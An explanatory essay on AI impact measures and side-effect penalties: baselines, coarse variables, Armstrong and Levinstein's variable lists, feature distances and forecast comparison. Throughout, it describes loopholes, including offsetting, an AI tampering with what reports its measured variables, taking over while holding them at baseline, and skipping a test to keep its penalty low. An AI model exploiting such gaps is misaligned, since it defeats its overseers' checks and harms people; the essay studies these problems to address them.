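# Measuring an AI agent's impact on abstract objects rather than atoms

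## What an impact measure is, and why it cannot count atoms

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a number representing how much an AI agent's behaviour changes the world, compared with some reference such as the world in which the agent does nothing. Designers multiply this number by a weight and subtract the result, the impact penalty, from the reward the agent earns for its task. They hope this produces an agent that does its job and otherwise leaves things alone, without anyone having to list everything it should leave alone. Researchers have worked on such measures since the mid-2010s, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, and have tested them largely in small simulated worlds.

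The measured impact depends on how one describes the world. Describing it in atoms gives useless numbers, even though atoms look like the most neutral choice. Much of the theory in this area is therefore about how to describe the world in terms of larger, more abstract things, such as vases, people and prices, and who or what gets to pick them.

### The robot, the box and the vase

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets to short and walls to damage, and listing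 everything the robot might harm may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to preserve the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain at its task.

Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons to look for a general way of handling side effects rather than leaving each designer to deal with them task by task. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, side effects tend to be bad, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random disturbance is more likely to spoil the arrangement than to improve it. This second reason makes "change" a plausible but rough stand-in for "harm".

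The same worry applies to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly addressed it during evaluation, by checking how models behave in risky situations. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested an explicit penalty in an experiment where language-model agents could grant favours, some of them traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less. The experimenters could specify what to protect because they knew it beforehand, whereas an impact measure is meant for cases where nobody has listed what needs protecting.

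### The general form of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's overall utility as

U = u − μR

where u is the utility the agent gets from its task, R is the impact measure, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They wanted u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, and R to have none. Otherwise an agent could accept any amount of impact in exchange for a large enough gain at its task.

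Later work mostly puts the same idea into a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of acting in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a "noop" action, which has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. At each step their agent receives

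r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between the actual state and the baseline, and β does the job of μ.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that delivering the box adds 1 to the robot's utility and each step subtracts 0.01, and that the direct route takes five steps and the detour seven. The direct route then has a utility of 0.95 and the detour 0.93, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase. Now let R be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it does not, with μ = 0.1. The direct route drops to 0.85 and the detour stays at 0.93, so the robot takes the detour. The penalty does not forbid breakage outright, so the robot can still do tasks that require some. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette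 can be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

Anyone who defines R has to choose a baseline (the world used for comparison), a deviation measure (the rule that turns the difference between the actual world and the baseline into a number), and the variables over which to compute that difference. Krakovna and colleagues separated the baseline from the deviation measure and showed that each can create its own bad incentives. For instance, a penalty based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

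The choice of variables is easier to overlook. In a small simulated world, the programmer has made it before anyone computes a penalty, because the state is already a short list of variables, such as where the agent and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. Amodei and colleagues noticed the problem and gave the example of a spinning fan, which may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the state is represented and which distance is used. A state that records only whether the fan is on stays the same while the fan spins, whereas one that records the positions of the blades keeps changing.

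### Baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. Using this baseline also penalizes the agent for changes that others cause. In a toy sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, the agent therefore takes a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a hungry customer from eating it.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, if it had never been turned on. This baseline can lead to what the literature calls offsetting. For example, an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline world.

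The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing. A measure that uses this baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, and never penalizes doing nothing, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out.

On its own, this last baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline state.

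Other problems have been harder to fix. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that doing nothing is not a safe baseline for an agent driving a car on a highway. They also discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, in a house where wind through the open door would knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close it. The stepwise baseline is still used, however. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three options and adopts it.

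These faults all occur in worlds whose states are already given as lists of dishes, doors and vases, and a better baseline does not supply such a list.

### Counting atoms

Atoms are the obvious candidate for someone who wants to measure impact without listing which objects matter. Physics already defines atoms, and breaking a vase rearranges them, so nobody has to decide whether vases matter. One simple deviation measure counts the atoms that the agent's action affects at all. Another adds up how far each atom ends up from where it would have been in the baseline world.

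The count fails because every action affects every particle in its future light cone, meaning every particle that light could reach from the place and time of the action. When a robot moves its arm, the moving mass slightly alters the gravitational pull on everything else. For single molecules, these slight effects quickly grow large. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) gives the example of a butterfly as far away as the Andromeda galaxy. Its wing flap alters the gravitational force on an air molecule on Earth, and after about 30 collisions with other molecules, that molecule's direction of travel is completely uncertain. Those collisions take well under a microsecond in total.

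So the count is the same enormous number N whatever the robot does. In the example above, the direct route is now worth 0.95 − μN and the detour 0.93 − μN. The direct route is still worth 0.02 more for every value of μ, just as it was with no penalty. The measure has saturated, meaning that it is at its maximum for all actions and no longer affects which one the agent chooses.

The one exception is a baseline defined by the noop action. Doing nothing then scores zero by construction, and the penalty separates doing nothing from doing anything. The agent freezes when μ is large and behaves as though unpenalised when μ is small. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for any environment that is highly sensitive to the agent's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline removes even this exception, because a machine that is switched on but idle already differs physically from one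 that is switched off.

Probabilities do not help by themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein let X be the event that the AI is turned on and compare the probability of each possible world w given X with its probability given not-X. If w is a complete description, it either contains the running AI or does not, so one of the two probabilities is always zero. The two distributions therefore share no worlds, and the total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between distributions, equals its maximum of 1 whether the AI is harmless or catastrophic. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the approach, and it led them to group worlds by large-scale variables.

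Summed displacement is supposed to make small influences count for small amounts, but it can score stirring the air in a room about 80 times higher than smashing a vase. At ordinary temperature and pressure, a cubic metre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, nearly all of them made of two atoms, so a room of 50 cubic metres holds about 2.5 × 10²⁷ atoms of air. A 1 kilogram glass vase, treated as pure silica, holds about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms. If stirring the air leaves each atom a metre from where it would have been, the score is 2.5 × 10²⁷ atom-metres. Smashing the vase and scattering the pieces by a metre scores 3 × 10²⁵. Weighting atoms by their mass hardly helps, because the air weighs around 60 kilograms and the ratio only falls to 60.

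The error is large enough to change what the robot does. The vase has as many atoms as 0.6 cubic metres of air. A robot with a frontal area of 0.3 square metres sweeps through that much air in two extra metres of travel. If it drags the air along by a metre or so, a detour that adds two metres gets the same penalty as going straight through the vase. If the detour is slightly longer, the penalty favours going through the vase.

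Summed displacement also gives the same score to very different events. Carrying the vase a metre to one side without damaging it scores the same 3 × 10²⁵ as smashing it and scattering the pieces by a metre. Deleting the files on a computer, which Krakovna and colleagues mention as a side effect to avoid, moves hardly any matter and so scores almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that it matters little if the atoms that make up the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been.

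If the sum gives more weight to the atoms of the vase, the measure is no longer about atoms, because someone has to say which atoms make up the vase, and that their arrangement matters while the arrangement of the air does not.

### Two descriptions of one room

A *micro-state* is a complete low-level description of the room. In classical physics, that means three numbers for the position and three for the velocity of every atom, or about 1.5 × 10²⁸ numbers for the air alone. A *coarse variable* is a quantity that has the same value for many micro-states, such as whether the vase is intact, which side of the room the box is on, or the air temperature to the nearest degree. The *abstraction map* is the function that assigns to each micro-state its values of the coarse variables, such as (vase intact, box on the left, 20 °C). All micro-states with the same values form one cell, and grouping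 them this way is called *coarse-graining*.

In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write the map as a set of feature functions φ₁, …, φₙ, each of which takes a state and returns a number. These form a vector Φ(s), and the impact measure is a distance between Φ of the actual state and Φ of the baseline state. Stirring the air has zero impact because it moves the room between micro-states in the same cell, whereas smashing the vase moves the room into a different cell. At least in this room, the measure now ranks smashing the vase above stirring the air, and it no longer saturates. *Remarks on the Compatibility of Opposite Arrows of Time* notes that the microscopic states of gases are strongly coupled even over astronomical distances, but their macroscopic properties are not similarly sensitive to small perturbations.

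All of this depends on having the right map, and a coarse map can still be the wrong one. For example, "the total mass of glass in the room" is a coarse variable, but it doesn't change when the vase breaks. A measure built on it would show no impact if the robot smashed everything made of glass, as long as the pieces stayed in the room.

The same difficulty arises for the agent's own *ontology*, the set of things and variables that an agent or person uses to describe the world. A person's ontology for the room includes vases, but a robot's might include only obstacles and free floor. That robot would classify a vase in small enough pieces as free floor.

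We would therefore like a principled way to get from the micro-states to the map. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works on a mathematical theory of abstraction, proposed one in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. His example was a water bottle, which contains something like a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), yet six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid. Wentworth wants a definition of abstraction that would pick out the bottle as a natural thing to describe in our universe. He also expects many different kinds of agent to arrive at roughly the same abstractions.

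He gave impact as one of several reasons to want such a definition. He said people care about impact on macroscopic things, not on the motion of air molecules. He claimed that anyone with a robust notion of abstraction could use it to define an equally robust notion of impact.

The claim to be tested has two parts, and one could be true while the other is false. First, a theory of abstraction would have to find the coarse variables without a list of what people value. Second, changes in those variables would have to be the changes that people mind. In the room, a theory given only the atoms and the laws they obey should return "the vase is intact" among its variables, and a penalty computed over those variables should make the detour the better choice.

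## Measuring impact over a chosen list of large-scale variables

The oldest way to get coarse variables is to list them by hand, and to list so many that no single one has to be well chosen. Stuart Armstrong sketched this idea in 2012. He and Levinstein developed it as "twenty billion questions" in their paper on low-impact AI, dated 2015, which Armstrong (2017) announced in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*. Their sample variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions of such variables, if not billions.

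### Grouping worlds into cells

The list serves as the abstraction map. For any world w, the vector V_w holds the value of every variable on the list, and two worlds belong to the same cell if their vectors are equal. A continuous variable such as air pressure takes a slightly different value in almost every world, so the designer first has to divide it into intervals. The impact measure is then

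R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where X is the event that the AI is switched on, ¬X is the event that it is not, and the maximum runs over all worlds w. For each cell, one takes the probability that the world ends up there if the AI is on and subtracts the probability that it ends up there if the AI is off. R is the largest of these gaps, ignoring the sign.

Both probabilities are defined only if there is some chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the AI's start signal along a wire with a noisy stretch, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The chance can be as small as the designers like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is. Armstrong and Levinstein would also seal the AI in a box, so that people outside can tell whether it is running only from what it decides to do. But if the AI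 fails to start, its designers will probably try again, and then the baseline world also contains an AI.

The formula is useless without cells, because one of the two probabilities is zero for every completely described world. R would then equal the probability of the most likely world, which depends on how predictable the future is and can be the same for a harmless AI and a catastrophic one.

The billions of variables only serve to define the cells, so nobody has to measure them. The AI estimates R from its own predictions. The definitions can be rough. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the Shanghai closing numbers as the signal on one particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing, but this would be true whether the AI was on or off, so similar worlds would still share a cell. This is an advantage over approaches in which designers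 must define a term like "happiness" correctly before the AI can safely pursue it.

The list has to exclude variables that differ between X and ¬X whatever the AI does, however, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It can include the whole county's consumption, as long as the AI's share is too small to distinguish from random variation.

### A robot, a vase and a door

Suppose the list has only two variables, whether the vase is intact and whether the door is closed. Their values can combine in four ways, or cells. The invented probabilities below are for the end of the day with the robot off, with a careful robot that sometimes leaves the door open, and with a careless robot that usually breaks the vase.

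| Cell | Robot off | Careful robot | Careless robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, door closed | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Vase intact, door open | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Vase broken, door closed | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.60 |
| Vase broken, door open | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

For the careful robot, the gaps are 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0, so R = 0.02. For the careless robot, they are 0.60, 0.03, 0.585 and 0.045, so R = 0.60.

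In the earlier box example, the direct route was worth 0.95 to the robot and the detour 0.93. If the direct route is the careless action and the detour is the careful one, they are now worth 0.95 − 0.60μ and 0.93 − 0.02μ. Assume also that doing nothing earns 0 and has no impact. The robot then takes the detour for any weight μ between about 0.035 and 46.5. If μ is smaller, it breaks the vase, and if μ is larger, it does nothing.

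Armstrong and Levinstein considered finding μ by starting with a very large value and lowering it until the AI does something useful. This would work well in the example, because a designer who kept halving μ would land in the safe range about ten times before leaving it. But they warned that the safe range might be so narrow that one step takes the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might even be no safe range if news that the AI had done anything at all would spread and influence politics or later AI research, since every useful action would then have a large impact.

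The formula also gives R an upper limit, although its designers wanted none. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cannot exceed μ, and an AI that stands to gain more than μ will accept any impact.

The list must exclude the AI's own electricity meter. If we add the variable "the robot is drawing power" in this example, no cell is possible both with the robot on and with it off. Each gap is then the probability of a cell, and the largest is 0.90, for the cell in which the robot is off, the vase is intact and the door is closed. R is therefore 0.90 for both the careful robot and the careless one, so the robot goes back to taking the direct route.

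Adding the position of the box causes the same problem if the box never moves without the robot, because the penalty then applies to the change that people asked for. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing only worlds in which the desired result occurs, which requires that it could also occur without the AI. In their example, an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick is used instead if the AI is off. Let A be the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others. Without the AI, A has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty then compares worlds in which the AI's pick won with worlds in which a random pick won. The AI can make A more likely without penalty, but it has to leave everything else about as it would be after a lucky guess.

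They also describe a looser version that exempts the content of the AI's message from the penalty. That version still blocks other routes of influence, but the message itself may be dangerous.

### Why the maximum fails for a long list

Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to fall in any of N cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to fall in any of N entirely different cells. The AI has changed the outcome completely, but each cell's probability has changed by only 1/N, so R = 1/N, or 0.001 for N = 1,000. An AI that leaves the original distribution alone except for making one cell about one percentage point more likely has an R of about 0.01, ten times as high.

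R can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell, and a long list makes every cell unlikely. Suppose we add 20 yes-or-no variables to the vase and the door, all as random as coin flips and unaffected by the robot. Each of the four cells splits into about a million equally likely parts, and the careless robot's R falls from 0.60 to about 0.0000006. The careful robot's R falls by the same factor, so the designer could compensate by multiplying μ by about a million. With a billion such variables, the multiplier would have about 300 million digits.

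The maximum works against an AI that forces the world into one specific, previously unlikely outcome, because the probability of that cell rises to nearly 1. Armstrong and Levinstein expected a powerful, unconstrained AI to produce a highly optimised future of roughly this kind. But an AI could change everything people care about and still have a tiny R if it left the air pressure in Dhaka as random as before.

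They allowed that a "softer" version of the maximum might also work. An obvious candidate is total variation distance, which adds up the gaps over all cells and halves the sum. It gives 0.02 for the careful robot and 0.63 for the careless one, which is how much the careless robot raises the chance of a broken vase (from 0.02 to 0.65). It equals 1 for the N new cells, as it should, and doesn't change when we add coin flips that the robot doesn't affect.

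Total variation has the opposite fault on a long list, because slight changes add up. Suppose there are a billion independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 0.5 probability of yes, and the AI raises each probability to 0.501. On average, the number of yeses rises by a million, while its ordinary random fluctuation is only about 16,000. One could therefore tell almost with certainty which future had the AI in it, so total variation is almost exactly 1 and the measure saturates, as it did with atoms.

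A third option is to compare the variables one at a time and take the largest change in any single variable's probabilities. The careful robot scores 0.02, because the door's probabilities change by that much and the vase's do not change. The careless robot scores 0.63, because the vase's probabilities change by that much and the door's by only 0.015. The billion nudged variables score only 0.001, and coin flips have no effect on the score.

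This option misses changes in how variables depend on each other. Suppose a building has a 1% chance of fire, and its alarm rings exactly when there is a fire. A robot rewires the alarm so that it rings at random 1% of the time. The chances of a fire and of an alarm are both still 1%, so the measured impact is zero. A comparison of cells would detect the change, because the chance of a fire without an alarm has risen from 0 to 0.99%.

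For a very long list, it still seems better to compare variables one at a time, perhaps adding some important pairs. This misses some combinations, but that is a smaller fault than a penalty that is nearly 0, or nearly 1, for everything.

### Can more variables make up for bad ones?

Armstrong raised two objections to the list when he first proposed it. One was that an AI might hack the measurements. In theory, it could take over the cosmos while barely changing any country's GDP, though it would more plausibly interfere with whatever reports GDP to it. The other was that the cells might merge worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would consider the same. In the room, the cell "vase intact, door closed" includes worlds in which the robot has burned all the books. If "closed" means that the latch has caught, a door that is a millimetre ajar puts the world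 in a different cell.

He replied that each additional variable makes evasion harder. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. Just 300 yes-or-no variables give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They concede that an extremely powerful AI could seize control of the world and set the variables to any values it wanted, including their baseline values. The list is supposed to catch the AI before it begins any sweeping change.

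The reply is partly convincing for an AI that needs to reorganise the world to get what it wants, since doing that without disturbing markets, power grids and the weather is hard. But counting cells overstates the protection, because a thousand stock prices that rise and fall together constrain an AI little more than one does. The reply also conflicts with the formula it was meant to defend, because each extra random variable lowers the maximum.

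More importantly, adding more variables does not help if none of them responds to the harm. Breaking the vase does not predictably change the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Io or the Shanghai closing numbers, so the careless robot's impact, measured over the original list, is zero.

Naiff and Goel argue that features can be loosely chosen proxies. They note that people would count the disappearance of the Moon as a huge impact even if they cared only about its knock-on effects. They require that a large change in the proxy bring a large change in something people care about. This prevents false alarms, since the AI is penalized only for changes that matter. Catching harm requires the converse, that a large change in something people care about always brings a large change in some proxy. For example, a proxy that tracks the Moon's position would not detect a smashed vase.

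Another problem is that a series of AIs could have a large impact together even though each has a low one, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out. For example, each of fifty robots might raise the chance of an open door by only 0.02. Adding more variables to the list doesn't fix this problem.

### Distances between feature vectors

The formula for R treats all cells as equally different from one another. A world in which the temperature is one degree off is as far from the baseline world as one in which it is fifty degrees off. Naiff and Goel's version, in which each feature function returns a number, keeps track of how far apart the values are. As an example of a distance, they give the expected max-norm,

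D = E[ max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)| ]

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state and E is the average over whatever is random. One takes the feature that differs most between the two states and averages that difference over the possible outcomes.

The size of a change in a feature depends on its units. If one feature is the Shanghai index in points and another is 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, a two-point move in the index counts as a larger impact than breaking the vase. Somebody has to put the features on a common scale, which means deciding how many index points a vase is worth.

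Randomness also inflates this distance. For example, the vase and the door can both be features with values 0 and 1, with the probabilities in the table. If the actual and baseline worlds are drawn independently, even an idle robot has a D of 0.18, because the two worlds sometimes differ by chance. The careful robot scores 0.20 and the careless one 0.72. With thousands of random features, at least one would almost always differ by chance, and every robot would score close to 1. To avoid this, the designer can compare averages or probabilities for each feature, or have the same chance events occur in both worlds.

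One advantage of measuring the state of the world directly is that it doesn't matter who makes the change. If the AI builds a second machine that breaks the vase, D is the same as if the AI had broken it. Naiff and Goel contrast this with measures defined by what the agent itself can do, which an agent can sometimes get around by building another agent.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, turned a distance of this kind into a penalty that an agent receives step by step. In Naiff and Goel's account of it, the penalty for one step is

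γ · d(next state, next baseline) − d(current state, current baseline)

where d is a distance between feature vectors and γ is the discount factor. The agent pays when it moves away from the baseline and gets most of the payment back when it returns. When one discounts these penalties and adds them up, the intermediate terms cancel. If the agent starts at the baseline, what remains is γᵀ · d(final state, final baseline), where T is the number of steps. Griffin and colleagues proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact.

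For example, let γ be 0.9 and let an open door count as a distance of 1. If a robot opens the door on its second step, it receives a penalty of 0.81, discounted back to the start. Leaving the door open during the third step reduces the penalty by 0.081, and closing it on the fourth removes the remaining 0.729, so the total is zero. If the robot never closes the door, the total after four steps is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

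This gives the robot a reason to close the front door behind it when it goes shopping, which the stepwise inaction baseline does not. But the robot receives no penalty for temporary harm if the features recover by the end, so it could shut someone in a cupboard for an hour as long as it let them out. Discounting creates another loophole, since a robot that can postpone the end of its task receives a smaller penalty for the same damage.

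Griffin and colleagues tested their penalties in a range of grid worlds and report that the agents avoided side effects and could still complete their tasks. The penalties work with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without building a model of the environment. The paper also gives the exact conditions under which a wrongly chosen penalty still leads to the same best behaviour as the right one, and bounds the error when it doesn't. These bounds are useful because hand-picked features will inevitably be somewhat wrong.

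### Asking people which features may change

Krakovna and colleagues doubted that predefined features would scale, because picking them by hand takes a great deal of human input. One way to reduce the work is to let the agent ask about a few features when the answers would affect its plans. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) develops a method for this. The agent sorts the features of its environment into those it knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it has not been told about. It treats the unknown features as forbidden until someone gives permission, and looks for the best plan that never enters a state in which a forbidden or unknown feature has changed.

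In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. Other paths require opening a door, and some of those also require moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. A third box and another door are nowhere near any sensible path.

The robot first works out which features it may need to ask about. It finds its best plan assuming it may change any feature. In this plan it crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then forbids itself to touch the carpet and plans again. In the new plan it moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too. It keeps forbidding different combinations of features until its plans involve no new ones. The third box and the other door never appear in a plan, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

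If the robot may ask only one question, covering a limited number of features, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse the robot does than it would have done by asking a different question. Suppose that crossing the carpet is worth 10, going through the door is worth 8, and a long way round that changes nothing is worth 4, and that the robot may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits and the door would have been fine. The robot then gets 4 when it could have had 8, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits and the carpet would have been fine. The robot then gets 4 when it could have had 10, a regret of 6. It therefore asks about the carpet, which has the smaller maximum regret.

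Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places, over 1,500 trials. Like an exhaustive search, it always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, but it took less computing time than the search as the number of features per question grew. A simpler method that adds features to the question one at a time often did as well for short questions. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four features out of ten relevant ones.

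The robot never changes a feature without permission, so a poor question leaves it with a slower route but not an unsafe one. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), deals with the case in which the robot knows of no safe plan. The robot then tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

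People often want to give answers more complicated than yes or no. Someone may not mind an open door as long as the robot closes it by the end, or may allow open interior doors only while the front door stays shut. The 2018 paper discusses such cases, and in the worst case the number of possibilities to consider grows to the size of the whole state space. For cases where people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. This is cautious, but it leaves the robot with fewer actions as more people answer.

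The ban on unapproved changes is also much stricter than a penalty, because it excludes any plan with even a small chance of changing a forbidden feature. If the wind might blow a door open no matter what the robot does, no plan satisfies the ban.

The robot also can't ask about anything its description of the world leaves out. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that might escape through an open door, but the robot in their example has features only for things like doors, carpets and boxes. It could ask whether it may open the door, and someone who had forgotten about the cat might say yes.

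## Effects that nobody can predict

Coarse variables keep the motion of air molecules out of an impact measure only while the effects of that motion stay small. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially until they change things that anyone would list, such as where a storm lands or who wins a close election. Naiff and Goel give the example of a person lifting a finger. The disturbance spreads through the weather and delays a conception somewhere by a few seconds, so the child has a different genetic makeup and changes the world in other ways. An agent that moves its arm therefore eventually changes coarse variables as well as atoms, and a measure of what actually differs still saturates, but later.

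How much later depends on the system. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophy paper about the butterfly effect, gives the timescale of chaos as about 5 seconds for a double pendulum and about 14 days for the weather.

Armstrong and Levinstein use an election to illustrate the problem. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. The election is so close that his vote decides it. The breakfast therefore changes the winner's name, which is a suitable coarse variable. Armstrong and Levinstein still think the AI's impact should count as low, because many minor effects could have swung such a close election.

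### Comparing forecasts

Their solution is to count only predictable changes. The formula for R already does this, because it compares the AI's forecasts for the worlds with and without the AI. In his 2012 sketch, Armstrong stressed estimating each probability first and then subtracting. Someone who instead estimates how much the two actual worlds differ will get a large number, even with no idea what the differences will be.

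Suppose that one hurricane will strike one of 100 regions whether or not the AI acts, and that nobody can predict which. The forecasts with and without the action both give each region a probability of 0.01, so the difference between them is zero. But the AI's action disturbs the air, so the hurricane takes a different path than it would have otherwise. If the two paths are effectively independent, the probability that they hit the same region is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the probability that the action changes which region is hit is 0.99.

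Now suppose the AI can aim the hurricane at region 7 and succeeds 90% of the time, with the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining regions.

| | Forecast for region 7 | Largest difference between forecasts | Chance that the actual worlds disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 0.01 | – | – |
| AI does ordinary work | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| AI aims at region 7 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A measure of actual difference gives the same score for ordinary work and for the attack. Comparing forecasts separates them.

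Many natural formulas measure the wrong one of these two quantities. Naiff and Goel recommend measuring predictable impact, but their expected max-norm, with one feature per region, is 0.99 for both ordinary work and the attack. Using the same chance events in both worlds removes ordinary randomness from that distance, but it doesn't help here, because the AI's own action is enough to send the hurricane elsewhere. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry on a website explaining AI alignment, describes a similar penalty proportional to the expected distance between outcomes. It warns that if any butterfly will move all the atoms in the atmosphere anyway, an agent might as well move them to where it wants them.

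### Why the two forecasts agree

An action can be called harmless even if the hurricane would have gone somewhere else without it, though this may seem odd. Park argues that an event can depend on an action in this way even though the action doesn't change the event's probability.

His argument uses phase space, the space of all possible states of the weather. Take all the states in which a certain butterfly flaps its wings and the rest of the atmosphere is in one exact state. These states form a small region. As time passes, the region stretches into ever finer threads until it is spread evenly through the whole space, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Mathematicians call this property *mixing*. It means that for any two coarse events A and B,

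P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t → ∞

The possible states of the weather spread out in the same way whether or not the butterfly flaps, so in the long run the flap barely changes the probability of a tornado in Texas.

But suppose the butterfly flapped and a tornado followed. Tornadoes are rare at any given place and time, so if the butterfly had not flapped, there would very probably have been no tornado. Park compares changing an event in the distant past to rolling the dice again. In the hurricane example, if region 7 was struck, there is a 99% chance that it would have escaped had the AI done nothing, even though the AI didn't make region 7 any more likely to be struck.

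Park contrasts this with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but in his case this is because the tornado would occur however he sneezed. Comparing forecasts gives zero for both the flap and the sneeze. This seems right for an impact penalty, since neither gives anyone a way to steer the weather.

The argument has limits. Park assumes deterministic classical physics and notes that the probabilities become exactly equal only after infinite time. In real weather, how much small errors grow also varies a lot. An action may well change the forecast for the next few hours, and the measure should count that.

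Mixing also creates a problem for the measure, because in a fully mixing system large disturbances fade from the forecast as well as small ones. If the AI aims a hurricane at a city next week, forecasts of next year's storms might be almost unaffected. The measure therefore has to compare forecasts for early dates too. Armstrong proposed using the largest deviation at any moment, so that a disaster next week counts even if forecasts for later dates barely change.

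### Harm to unknown victims

One worry is that the AI could release a poison and count its impact as zero because it doesn't know who will be hurt. Suppose each person in a town of 1,000 has a 0.001 chance of dying in an ordinary month. The AI releases a chemical that will kill ten of them at random, which raises each person's chance to about 0.011. If the list has one variable per person and the measure takes the largest change in any of them, the score is only 0.01, half of what the careful robot scored for sometimes leaving a door open.

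Adding a variable for the total number of deaths fixes this, because the AI can predict that people will die without knowing who they will be. The probability that at least ten people die that month rises from about one in ten million to 1, so the score is almost 1.

However, the total has to be narrow enough to show the effect. In a city with about 9,000 deaths a year, the yearly total varies randomly by around 95, so ten more deaths would change the probability that it falls in any given range by at most about 0.04. If those ten people were poisoned, a variable for deaths by poisoning would reveal the increase easily, but someone has to think of including it.

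A more serious problem arises when the AI doesn't know what the chemical does. Suppose it thinks the chemical is equally likely to raise everyone's risk of illness by 0.4 or to lower it by 0.4. On average, its forecast doesn't change, so the measured impact is zero. If it runs a laboratory test first, the measured impact becomes 0.4 whatever the result, so the AI has a reason not to run the test.

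This happens because the AI's forecast before the test is an average over what it might learn, so changes in opposite directions cancel. For a fixed plan, learning more about the world can raise the expected size of the difference between forecasts but can't lower it. A measure of actual difference would have given 0.4 before the test as well.

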